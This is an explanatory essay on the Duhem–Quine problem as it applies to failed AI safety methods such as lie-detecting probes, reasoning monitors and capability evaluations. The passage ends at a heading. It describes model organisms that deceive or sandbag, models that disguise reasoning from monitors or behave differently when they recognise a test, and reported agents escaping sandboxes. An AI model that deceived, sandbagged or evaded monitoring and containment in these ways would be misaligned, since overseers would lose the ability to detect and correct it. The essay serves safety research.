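# The Duhem–Quine problem when a trusted AI safety method fails

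## What does a failed test show, and what does it leave open?

The Duhem–Quine problem, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, concerns what a failed test shows. A test of a claim almost always relies on auxiliary assumptions, meaning anything besides the claim that must be true for the test to give the predicted result. A failed prediction therefore shows that the claim or at least one auxiliary assumption is false, but not which. AI safety researchers face this problem when a method they trusted fails. For example, the Apollo probe is a tool from Apollo Research for detecting lies from a language model's internal workings. *Did you lie?* (Cooney et al., 2026) found that the probe separated lies from honest answers well on one set of test cases and much less well on another. The probe may not detect lying, or it may detect lying and the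 fault may be in the second set of cases or in how the researchers read the scores.

### Probes, monitors and evaluations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, to detect a property such as lying. Cooney and colleagues also built a probe. They told a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down. They asked it which country a famous city is in, and then whether it had just lied. They trained the probe on the activations at the point where the model answered yes or no. Probes can score very well on data like their training data. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports over 90% accuracy at telling deceptive arguments from non-deceptive ones in the larger reasoning models it tested, but only chance accuracy in the smallest models.

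A monitor is a person, program or model that checks a model's outputs or written reasoning for signs of trouble. For example, a second model might check the first one's reasoning to judge whether its answer was a lie. An evaluation is a set of tasks or scenarios run on a model to support a claim about what it can or will do. To test whether a model could help a burglar, a laboratory might give it fifty lock-picking questions and count the useful answers.

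To check any of these methods, researchers need cases where they already know the truth. One way to get them is to deliberately train a model to show a bad behaviour. Such a model is called a model organism. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reuses seven organisms with hidden goals from Cooney and colleagues, including a "sandbagger", which deliberately performs worse than it could.

Suppose a probe examines 100 lies and 100 honest answers, and flags 80 of the lies and 10 of the honest answers. Its true positive rate, the share of lies it flags, is 0.8, and its false positive rate, the share of honest answers it flags, is 0.1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers it classifies correctly, which here is (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85. Plain accuracy is misleading when lies are rare. With 990 honest answers and 10 lies, a probe that never flags anything is right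 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Unlike those three figures, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold, the score above which the probe flags an answer. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three lies score 9, 6 and 4 and two honest answers score 5 and 2, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. If every score then halves on new data, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold of 5.5, which caught two of the three lies before, catches none, and balanced accuracy drops to 0.5. A similar shift in scores can contribute to a mixed result like the Apollo probe's, whose AUROC fell from 0.91 on one test set to 0.68 on another, where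 its balanced accuracy was 0.5.

### The logic of a failed prediction

On the simplest picture of refutation, a hypothesis H implies an observation O, O does not occur, and so H is false. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, allows that some scientific claims do work this way. Kepler's first law has the planets moving in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and enough positions of a planet off any such ellipse would refute it. Most claims of interest need help before anything observable follows from them. Newton's laws of motion and gravity imply nothing about where Uranus will be tonight until an astronomer adds the masses of the Sun and the planets, the number of planets, and the assumption that no other forces matter. With those auxiliary assumptions written as A₁ to Aₙ, the argument becomes:

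> If H, A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ are all true, then O occurs.
>
> O does not occur.
>
> Therefore at least one of H, A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ is false.

As a matter of logic, a failed prediction shows only that at least one of the statements used to derive it is false. Let H be the claim that a certain probe detects lying by a certain model, and O the prediction that it will score lies above honest answers in a new test set. To get from H to O, a researcher must also assume A₁, that the answers marked as lies really are lies; A₂, that they resemble the training lies closely enough to produce the same signal; A₃, that the software reads the activations at the same layer and the same point in the text as before; and A₄, that the model has not changed since the probe was trained. A prediction about balanced accuracy would also require the old threshold to suit the new scores. Without that extra assumption,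 there are five statements, which can be true or false in 32 combinations. The failure of O rules out only the combination in which all five are true. The remaining 31 include combinations in which only H is false, only A₂ is false, or three or four statements are false at once.

The same form appears in a criminal case. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse Lucia de B* examines a calculation of how likely it was that so many incidents would fall in one Dutch nurse's shifts by chance. The probability was very small, which looked like evidence against chance. But to calculate it, the statistician had to make further assumptions about how incidents and shifts come about. Without an independent check on those assumptions, the improbable outcome might equally be evidence that one of them was wrong. If, say, emergencies were more common at night and the nurse worked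 more nights than her colleagues, the court could learn little about her from the small probability.

Cabot (2021) points out in *Le holisme de Duhem contre la thèse de Duhem-Quine* that a test needs auxiliary assumptions both to derive the prediction from the hypothesis and to connect the prediction with what an observer can see. Someone who reports a temperature of 19.75 °C, for example, sees a column of liquid between two marks and relies on physics to infer the temperature. In a lie-detection test, the connection between prediction and observation depends largely on the labels, which can be wrong. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), earlier benchmarks often confuse a model's lack of knowledge with deception. If a model gives a false answer that it believes, a probe is right to assign a low deception score, but such a benchmark counts this as a miss.

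Two episodes in astronomy show that a failed prediction can be the fault of either the theory or an auxiliary assumption. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Adams and Leverrier kept the theory, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and calculated where an eighth would have to be. Observers found Neptune in 1846, less than a degree from the predicted place. Mercury's orbit didn't match the theory either. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun advances faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 41 seconds of arc a century in Newcomb's 1898 figure. Leverrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody could find it. The explanation came in 1915 from Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity and gives about 43 seconds. Astronomers could not have told from the failed predictions alone that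 adding a planet would work for Uranus but not for Mercury.

### Duhem and the speed of light

Duhem's argument is in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). Duhem thought that a physiologist who cuts a nerve root to find out whether it controls movement can put his theory of the nerves aside while he watches the animal. A physicist needs physics to adjust his instruments and interpret every reading, so he cannot put it aside. He therefore relies on a whole group of theories, and if the effect he predicted does not appear, he learns that there is "at least one error" in the group, but not where.

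His best-known example is a contest between two theories of light. Newton's emission theory treats light as a stream of tiny projectiles that matter attracts and repels at very short range. Together with several further assumptions, this implies that when light passes from one medium into another, the index of refraction equals its speed in the second medium divided by its speed in the first. The index for light entering water from air is about 1.33, so light should travel about a third faster in water. On the wave theory of Huygens, Young and Fresnel, it should travel more slowly there. In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the two speeds using a rotating mirror that produced two spots of light, one colourless and one greenish. The greenish spot would appear to the left of the colourless one if light were faster in water and to the right if it were slower, and it appeared to the right.

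Foucault concluded that the system of emission was incompatible with the facts. Duhem agreed that the system as a whole was, but he rejected the view of François Arago, the physicist who had proposed the test, that it refuted the idea that light consists of projectiles. The error could equally lie in an assumption about how matter acts on the projectiles, and Duhem was confident that physicists who tried could have built a projectile theory to fit Foucault's result. He could point to a related case in which a claim had been rescued this way. Otto Wiener had tested F. E. Neumann's claim about the direction of vibration in polarised light, and the bands of light and dark that it predicted did not appear. Henri Poincaré pointed out that Neumann's claim survives if one drops the separate assumption that the mean kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light, and uses the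 mean potential energy instead.

From this Duhem concluded that physics has no crucial experiments, meaning experiments that refute one of two rival hypotheses and thereby prove the other. He gave two reasons. First, Foucault's test compared two whole systems of optics, so the error might lie somewhere other than the losing system's central hypothesis. Second, even if everything else in both systems were beyond doubt, disproving one hypothesis would prove the other only if no third were possible, and a physicist can never know that. By then James Clerk Maxwell had already proposed a third, that light is an electromagnetic disturbance. Physicists later returned to particles of light as well, and Cabot, following the philosopher Carl Hempel, notes that Foucault's result counts against the particle conception within Newton's theory but not within Einstein's.

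Some philosophers find the conclusion too strong. Cassini (2015) re-examines the 1850 experiments of Foucault and Hippolyte Fizeau and defends the existence of crucial experiments, partly on the ground that the results can be described in terms that favour neither theory. That answers a worry about the observation, since light is slower in water whichever theory one holds, but it doesn't answer Duhem's question about the derivation. Duhem himself thought that the projectile theory's last defender was right to give it up after 1850, but he credited the "good sense" of scientists rather than logic.

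Duhem also wrote that a physicist with a failing theory is in the position of a doctor rather than a watchmaker. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel, but a doctor cannot dissect the patient and has to infer the source of the illness from disorders that affect the whole body.

### Quine's wider claim

*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) rejects two beliefs that Quine attributed to empiricists. The first is that each statement about the world has its own range of experiences that would count for or against it. The second is that some statements, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true by virtue of meaning alone, so no experience counts against them. Quine argued that statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body". He pictured human knowledge as a fabric that touches experience along its edges. A conflict at the edge forces a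 change somewhere inside, but leaves a good deal of freedom about where. Someone who expects brick houses on Elm Street and sees none will normally give up the belief about the houses, but could instead doubt that this is Elm Street or decide that they are hallucinating. On Quine's view, people can keep any statement if they make drastic enough changes elsewhere, and no statement is safe from revision, including the laws of logic. He mentions a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law of the excluded middle, which says that a statement is either true or not true.

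Quine credits Duhem with the doctrine in a note to the later version of his essay, and it is now named after both of them, but Gillies explains how much their positions differ. Duhem limited his thesis to physics, exempting physiology and parts of chemistry, while Quine applied his to every statement. Duhem also thought a test involves a limited group of assumptions, whereas for Quine "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". Gillies finds Quine's claim implausible. Adams and Leverrier used many assumptions to calculate the orbit of Uranus, but none about bees making honey from nectar, and no error about bees could have explained their failed prediction.

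Duhem's restriction to physics is also hard to maintain, because a physiologist who uses a thermometer trusts the physics behind it. Duhem admitted that this makes little difference "from the standpoint of logic". Gillies therefore proposes a combined thesis, in which the problem affects high-level theoretical hypotheses in any field, including mathematics and logic, but the group under test on a given occasion is limited. This thesis suits a failed probe better than Duhem's or Quine's. The hypotheses that could be at fault extend well beyond the physics of the hardware but fall far short of the whole of human knowledge, so an investigator can at least begin to list them.

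### Two kinds of underdetermination

Duhem's two reasons against crucial experiments belong to two problems that philosophers now distinguish. Both are forms of underdetermination, which means that the available evidence does not settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls them holist and contrastive. In holist underdetermination, which is the Duhem–Quine problem proper, a prediction has failed and the evidence does not settle which of the beliefs behind it to give up. Contrastive underdetermination can arise without a failed prediction, when rival theories fit the same evidence, as Maxwell's theory and the older wave theory both fitted Foucault's result.

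Curve-fitting is a simple example of contrastive underdetermination. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and a new point rules out infinitely many of them but still leaves infinitely many. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) applies the same idea to machine learning, where for any prediction, infinitely many models fit all the past data and also make that prediction. How much this matters for science is disputed. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, regards the general thesis that evidence never rules out every rival theory as little more than speculation based on a poor account of induction.

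Solving one problem would not solve the other. An astronomer who knew that Newton's theory was the source of the error in Mercury's predicted orbit would still have had to find general relativity. A scientist who knew that a theory had no serious rival would still not know whether a failed prediction was due to the theory or the telescope.

In lie detection, the contrastive problem can lead into the holist one. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small language model's honest and false answers about geography, and the probe then perfectly separated honest from false answers about science and history. This result fits the hypothesis that the probe detects deception whatever the subject. It fits equally well a rival hypothesis that *Rift* raises, that the probe recognises a template common to all the lies. No prediction has failed yet, so there is no need to decide which assumption is at fault.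 Suppose the probe then does badly on lies in a different format. It may have been relying on the template, but the new lies may also be mislabelled, or the model may represent the two kinds of lie differently.

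## Which assumptions stand behind a probe, a monitor and an evaluation?

An investigator could explain a failure of the geography probe in *Rift* by rejecting any one of several assumptions behind the probe. To choose between these explanations, the investigator first needs to list the assumptions.

### A lie-detecting probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer produces a set of activations for each token. The simplest kind of probe is linear. It takes the activations h₁ to hₙ at one layer and token, multiplies each by a weight that it learned in training, and adds the results to get a score, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ. The claim that such a probe detects lying rests on at least six assumptions:

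1. The model holds the belief that it contradicts, so the answers labelled as lies really are lies.
2. The model's activations carry honesty in a form that a linear classifier can read.
3. The probe tracks honesty and not something that accompanies it, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation).
4. What the probe learned from its training examples carries over to the new cases.
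5. The probe reads the right layer and the right token.
6. The researchers set the threshold, and coded it, as they described.

A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The training may have changed its belief, or taught it the sentence as a reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Prompts can create the same problem. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop this identity. An instruction to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the plain statement changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case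 its claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

*Telling FIBS* counts a model as believing a statement if any one of three conditions holds. The first is that the conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a file the model has just read. The second is that the model reliably makes the statement once researchers remove the pressure to say the opposite. The third is that the model did well in training in a way that required taking the statement to be true. The Gemini experiment shows that comparing two prompts can mislead, because a prompt that seems to pressure a model into lying may instead have changed what the model believes.

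Assumption 2 requires the lies to have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just a huge table of stored answers. Some of the answers might deceive people, but nothing in the table's workings would distinguish those answers from the rest. A more realistic comparison is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. Its search may simply keep finding these moves, without the program having any representation of a discovered attack.

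Even if the activations encode honesty, a linear probe may be unable to detect it. Suppose two activations are both high or both low when a model is honest, and exactly one of them is high when it lies. No choice of weights and threshold separates the two cases. More flexible probes can detect such patterns. One of the probes in *Telling FIBS* is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. *Telling FIBS* reports that its probes are highly effective on the hidden-goal organisms for which Cooney and colleagues had found probes weak. But its probes were also trained on about 153,000 varied conversations, so the improvement does not show that the earlier probes were weak because they were linear.

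Researchers can easily violate assumption 3 by accident. The Apollo probe learned from examples in which some system prompts encouraged honesty and others encouraged deception. A probe could separate these examples by detecting the instruction to deceive, and would then miss lies told without one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests for a related confusion. The researchers told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A user would then expect falsehoods, so they labelled the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of about 0.55 on this set. A probe trained on this set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which means it mostly ranked them the wrong way round. This would happen if the probe had learned to recognise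 true statements rather than breaches of expectation.

In the same experiments, Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on one type worked well on the others. It did poorly, with an AUROC again of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which a model gives one answer to a science question and then switches to another because a user who claims expertise prefers it. But a single linear probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them. The poor transfer therefore did not show that assumption 2 was false, because a linear probe that covered every kind existed and training on one type had not produced it.

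Other lie detectors have the same weakness. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies from open-source models. On unfamiliar cases, these detectors barely beat models that had only been prompted to detect lies. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Adam-Day, Cundy and Gleave studied a scheme in which a lie detector picks out suspicious responses for expensive review by humans or another trusted source. The detector could wrongly flag many honest responses when the later data differed from its training data.

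A probe may also read the wrong layer or the wrong tokens. Ying and colleagues used layer 33 of their main model because probes there transferred best among the five types of statement, but another layer might suit sycophantic lies better. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes transfer well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of each conversation improved the transfer significantly, which suggests that the information was still present in the model and the probe had failed to detect it. Averaging over a whole answer, as the Apollo probe does, can hide a short lie. If ten tokens of a 200-token answer score 8 and the rest score 1, the average is only 1.35.

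The Apollo probe violated assumption 6. According to the published description, each answer's score was the average over its tokens, and the threshold was the score that only 1% of ordinary answers exceed. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code pooled the tokens of all the answers and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of tokens exceed. Suppose that of 100 honest answers, 98 have 200 tokens each, with token scores spread between 0 and 3, and the other two have one token each and score 8 and 9. The two short answers contribute only 2 of the 19,602 tokens, so the pooled threshold is below 3 and the probe flags both of them. To flag only one answer in 100, the threshold must be at least 8, and the probe then misses every lie that scores less. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the real calculation, the share of lies that the probe caught on one test set fell from 96% to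 73.2%.

These assumptions are not independent. If a probe tracks the system prompt, which violates assumption 3, it will also fail to carry over to conversations with different prompts, which violates assumption 4. An investigator who concludes only that the probe did not carry over may have done little more than restate the failure, and still has to find out what the probe learned instead.

### A monitor that reads written reasoning

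Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If a monitor reads that reasoning and finds nothing suspicious, this supports the claim that the model had no harmful plan only on the following assumptions:

- The model cannot carry out a harmful plan without writing it down.
- The written reasoning matches the computation that produces the model's answer.
- The model has not learned to disguise its reasoning, either in code or by leaving things out.
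- The monitor is capable enough to recognise a bad plan and honest enough to report it.

Smith and colleagues think that current models struggle to deceive in complex ways without putting the deception into words, but they expect this to change. Models can do more and more work without writing anything, and future ones may not reason in natural language at all. Also, if developers reward reasoning that looks innocent, a model may learn to write such reasoning without changing its behaviour. *Telling FIBS* refers to numerous incidents in which developers of leading models accidentally put this kind of pressure on written reasoning.

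The monitor in *Did you lie?* was a second language model, which rated its confidence that the first had lied from 0 to 10 and flagged ratings of 8 or more. On prompted lies, its balanced accuracy was 0.98 for Kimi K2.6 but 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama is not a reasoning model, so the monitor had little to read beyond its answer. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the method also assumes the monitor is trustworthy.

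### An evaluation

The claim that a model can't or won't do something dangerous covers far more situations than an evaluation can include. To get from the results to the claim, evaluators have to assume that:

- they drew out the best performance the model is capable of (elicitation);
- the tasks resemble the situations that the claim is about (realism);
- the model does not behave differently because it recognises the test (evaluation awareness);
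- the scoring counts successes as successes and failures as failures (scoring);
- the model can reach only the files, tools and networks that the evaluators intended (isolation).

Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The model may fail a hacking task, for example, because the evaluators gave it a bad prompt or left out a tool that a real attacker would supply.

Smith and colleagues tested realism by showing several models the system prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and asking whether they would be likely to see such prompts in deployment. Most of the models judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked to guess the job of a prompt's author, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named AI safety researchers for MASK prompts but seldom for real ones. Smith and colleagues point out that the question itself may have drawn the models'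 attention to how artificial the prompts were. Evaluation awareness is separate from realism, because a model might recognise a realistic test from a small clue or fail to recognise a crude one. A model that recognises a test of lie detectors could lie clumsily during the test and save subtler lies for deployment.

Scoring can go wrong even in a multiple-choice test. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the answer key of WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. The model flagged 20% of the questions as having the wrong answer marked as correct, 8% as ambiguous or having several correct answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. The model makes mistakes too, but a manual check of some questions found a similar error rate in the test.

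As for isolation, *Telling FIBS* cites recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments they were running in, and hacked companies and governments. An agent that escapes during a test may also find the answers elsewhere, and its score will then not measure the skill the evaluators meant to test.

### Is the method at fault, or the test?

A test of a probe relies on all the assumptions behind the probe, plus others about the test itself. If the activations carry no readable signal of honesty, or the probe reads the wrong layer, the probe itself is defective. But if the test's labels are wrong, even a probe that works perfectly may score poorly.

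Assumption 1, that the labelled lies are lies, matters for both the training data and the test data. Errors in the training data may lead the probe to learn to detect something other than lies, while errors in the test data affect only its score. Cooney and colleagues examined a test set from an earlier benchmark in which a model counts as lying if it answers a WMDP question correctly in neutral settings and incorrectly when the question sounds dangerous. Their checking model disputed the official answer in 34% of the samples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. They are uncertain how much this matters for published results, because a wrong answer key doesn't show what the model believed. In the worst case, where every disputed sample is in the wrong group, a perfect probe would flag only 66% of the supposed lies and clear only 87% of the supposedly honest answers, for a balanced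 accuracy of 0.765.

A faulty test can also make a method look better than it is. Cooney and colleagues kept only conversations in which a model organism's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They did this to make sure the lies were real, but it favoured the monitor that reads the reasoning. They say the monitor's balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these organisms is partly due to this selection.

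Whether assumption 4 belongs to the method or to the test depends on what the probe's developers claimed. If they said that it detects lies in general, poor results on sycophantic lies count against their claim. If they said only that it detects false statements of fact, a tester who uses sycophantic lies is also assuming that these are like false statements of fact. Testers who use a different version of the model make a similar assumption about the two versions. Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary statements in two versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the original version and 0.62 in the version further trained for chat.

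The same question arises when an incident seems to refute an evaluation. If a deployed model does something that its evaluation suggested it could not do, the evaluators may have failed to draw out its full ability. But the incident may also have involved a newer version of the model, or tools outside the evaluation's stated scope.

### Stating the assumptions in advance

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require AI developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts should review the justifications. It lists three assumptions behind evaluations of existing models and seven more behind forecasts about future ones. Several concern threat vectors, the routes by which a system could cause harm. Others concern proxy tasks, which stand in for dangerous tasks in a test, and precursor capabilities, which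 evaluators expect to see before the dangerous ones appear.

| What must be true | Barnett and Thiergart's view of whether developers can justify it |
|---|---|
| **Existing models** | |
| Evaluators have considered all relevant threat vectors | Perhaps for misuse by people; much harder for systems acting on their own |
| A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous task | Potentially for misuse; unclear for systems acting on their own |
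| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full capabilities | Perhaps for misuse; currently unclear for systems acting on their own |
| **Future models** | |
| Evaluators have considered all threat vectors relevant to the next models | Perhaps in time for misuse; not feasible for systems acting on their own |
| Proxy tasks are a good measure of precursor capabilities | Similar difficulties to proxy tasks for existing models |
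| Dangerous capabilities cannot develop without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Evaluators have drawn out the precursor capabilities | Similar difficulties to elicitation for existing models |
| Enough extra computing power separates precursors from dangerous capabilities for evaluators to notice in time | No, because no method can predict the gap |
| Evaluators track everything that increases capabilities | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
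| Forecasts from evaluations are accurate | Not yet, because no track record exists |

Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about evaluating misuse because evaluators can give themselves advantages over malicious users. For example, evaluators can test a version of the model that has had no safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. To evaluate a system that acts on its own, they would need to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and the system might find routes to harm that no human has thought of.

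They still want developers to run evaluations whose assumptions nobody can justify, since the results can be informative, but they don't want developers to cite those evaluations as evidence of safety. They suggest that regulation could halt development if an evaluation reveals too much danger, or if a developer doesn't state its assumptions or defend them adequately. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold with very high probability. They think developers could not meet that standard for several of the ten assumptions, so a regulator who applied it strictly might have to stop some development immediately.

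Barnett and Thiergart call their list "non-exhaustive". For example, it does not include scoring or isolation as separate assumptions. Adding them would improve the list, but nobody could show that the longer list was complete, because that would require showing that nothing outside it could make the prediction fail. A developer could add a final assumption that nothing else interferes, much as astronomers assumed that no other forces affected the orbit of Uranus. This would make the list formally complete, but it would not tell anyone what to check. The first item in the table already has this form, because it assumes that the evaluators' list of threat vectors leaves nothing out.

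More testing would not close the gap either. In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Luigi Scorzato points out that scientists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before discovering that they do not always hold. Assumptions can fail in situations that nobody can yet foresee. One listed assumption can also hide several others. Anyone listing what the Apollo probe relied on would have counted "The threshold flags 1% of ordinary answers" as a single assumption. Whether the 1% referred to answers or to tokens mattered only after Cooney and colleagues had followed the description and failed to reproduce the published result.

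## Does logic leave every assumption equally open to blame?

Logic alone gives no reason to blame one assumption behind a failed prediction rather than another. Cooney and colleagues could have blamed the computer's arithmetic instead of the Apollo probe's threshold code without breaking any rule of logic, but nobody would have suspected the arithmetic first. Bayesians explain such preferences with probabilities, and other philosophers have tried to explain them without any.

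### Duhem's good sense

Duhem imagined two physicists facing the same failed prediction. One keeps the foundations of the theory and adjusts the assumptions around them, while the other attacks the foundations. Neither makes a logical mistake, so neither can prove the other wrong. But Duhem wrote that "Pure logic is not the only rule for our judgments". He thought that after enough repairs it becomes unreasonable to keep defending the old foundations, and that physicists use good sense to judge when they have reached that point. He admitted that good sense is vague and doesn't lead everyone to the same judgment at the same time, which is why physicists can quarrel for years over whether to keep a theory's foundations.

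This is a fair description of how scientists behave, but it doesn't tell an investigator what to do next. Mättig and Stöltzner (2018), in *Model Choice and Crucial Tests*, find good sense "too vague for large-scale experiments in particle physics". They think it is at best an umbrella term for the particular strategies experimenters use to check their results.

### Is a rescue always available?

In *The Duhemian Argument* (1960) and a longer paper two years later, Adolf Grünbaum challenged Quine's claim that people can keep any statement, whatever the evidence. Suppose a hypothesis H and an auxiliary assumption A together imply O, but O′ happens instead. Logic allows a defender of H to give up A. But to rescue H fully, the defender needs a new assumption A′ that together with H implies O′. Grünbaum argued that logic does not guarantee that a non-trivial A′ exists.

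Trivial rescues are always available. Grünbaum's example was the claim that ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans, which anyone can save by using "ordinary buttermilk" to mean arsenic. A defender could also adopt O′ as the new assumption, but that would explain nothing. In a 1962 letter to Grünbaum, Quine called Grünbaum's argument persuasive and said that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial". Quine had needed the thesis only to argue that statements do not each have their own separate empirical content, and for that purpose he didn't mind rescues that change the meanings of words.

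Grünbaum's point means that anyone who defends a failed method by blaming another assumption has to show how that assumption could account for the result. Suppose a probe used to flag 80% of lies and 10% of honest answers, but flags only 50 of the 100 answers labeled as lies in a new test. Its developers say the new labels are wrong. For wrong labels to explain the result, about 43 of the 100 supposed lies would have to be honest answers, since 57 × 0.8 + 43 × 0.1 is about 50. That claim is specific and easy to check, even though "the labels are wrong" sounds like an excuse that is always available.

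Even a repair that accounts for the failed prediction may make other predictions fail. Reynolds (2018), in *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem*, gives an example from astronomy. For a star of mass m circling a galaxy's central mass M at distance r, Newton's theory gives GMm/r² = mv²/r, where G is the gravitational constant, so the star's speed v is √(GM/r). Stars farther from the centre should therefore move more slowly. Vera Rubin and colleagues measured 21 spiral galaxies and found that the speeds hardly fall. The derivation's three explicit premises are Newton's second law, his law of gravitation and the formula for acceleration in a circle. Almost nobody blames the third, because it follows from the definition of acceleration and Euclidean geometry, and changing it would disrupt nearly all of physics.

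The law of gravitation is easier to change. Adding a term makes the force mM(G/r² + A/r), where A is a new constant. Then v² = M(G/r + A), and at large distances the speed approaches √(AM), which matches the observations. But Reynolds reports that this repair fails for at least two reasons. A replacement for an old law has to preserve everything the old law predicted correctly, so physicists have far fewer possible repairs than logic alone would allow.

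### What is possible and what is reasonable

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some sociologists and feminist critics of science use the Duhem–Quine problem to argue that something other than evidence must settle which belief scientists give up, typically their political interests or pursuit of power. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, replies that such arguments treat whatever is logically possible as reasonable. Quine's observer, who sees no brick houses on Elm Street, can consistently decide that he is hallucinating, but that would be a poor reason to keep believing the houses are there.

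As Mättig and Stöltzner explain, Laudan accepts that evidence may leave more than one theory standing, but denies that the remaining theories are all equally good. This answers people who think any choice among them is acceptable, but an investigator who reasonably suspects two assumptions still needs a standard for comparing them.

### Repairs that predict something new

Imre Lakatos offered such a standard in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He called a repair progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of its new predictions come true, and degenerating if it only removes the conflict with the evidence. Adams and Leverrier's repair was progressive because it predicted roughly where observers would find Neptune. Leverrier's repair for Mercury also predicted a new planet, Vulcan, but that prediction failed.

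The same standard applies to a probe that does badly on long conversations. Its developers could remove the conflict by saying only that long conversations are different, but that would give them nothing new to test. If they instead say the probe reads the wrong tokens, they can predict that adding a fixed phrase to the end of each conversation will improve its scores, as it did in the experiments on conversational formats.

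Lakatos's standard often works too slowly to guide a decision. He imagined an astronomer who explains a planet's odd path by an unseen planet, the failure to find that planet by a cloud of dust, and the failure to find the cloud by a magnetic field that disturbed the instruments. Each proposal is testable, and the next might succeed. Lakatos set no limit on how long this may go on. Mättig and Stöltzner quote his view that no experiment is crucial "at the time it is performed (except perhaps psychologically)". A company that has to decide this week whether to keep relying on a monitor cannot wait for a judgment that comes only in hindsight.

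### Testing a suspect separately

Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute its hypotheses, agreed with Duhem that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. Reynolds quotes Popper's advice to guess which part is at fault, "perhaps helped by independent tests of some portions of the system". Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel ran such a test in the 1820s, when astronomers were puzzling over Uranus. He suspected that the gravitational pull on a body depends on its chemical composition. He tested this without relying on observations of Uranus by comparing pendulums made of different materials, found no such effect and dropped the idea.

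In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), Deborah Mayo sets a stricter standard for such a test. She argues that data support an assumption only if they agree with it and the test would very probably have exposed the assumption if it were false. She calls such a test severe. In the probe example, wrong labels could explain the result only if 43 of the 100 supposed lies were honest answers. If a competent checker examines 20 of them at random and finds no mistakes, we can reject that explanation, because with so many errors the checker would almost certainly have found at least one. The check doesn't rule out a few errors, though, because if only 2% of the labels were wrong, the checker would have had about a one in three chance of finding one.

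One of Mayo's examples is the 1919 solar eclipse, when British astronomers measured how far the Sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 seconds of arc at the Sun's edge, and a Newtonian calculation predicted 0.87. One telescope at Sobral in Brazil gave 0.93, but the astronomers set this result aside because they thought the Sun's heat had distorted the telescope's mirror. Mayo defends this decision, even though it looks like blaming the equipment for an unwelcome answer, because the evidence for the distortion did not depend on either theory of gravity. The star images were blurred, although the same instrument had been in focus a few nights before.

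A separate test also has auxiliary assumptions, such as that whoever checks the labels is competent, but it should not share the suspect assumption with the test that failed.

### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

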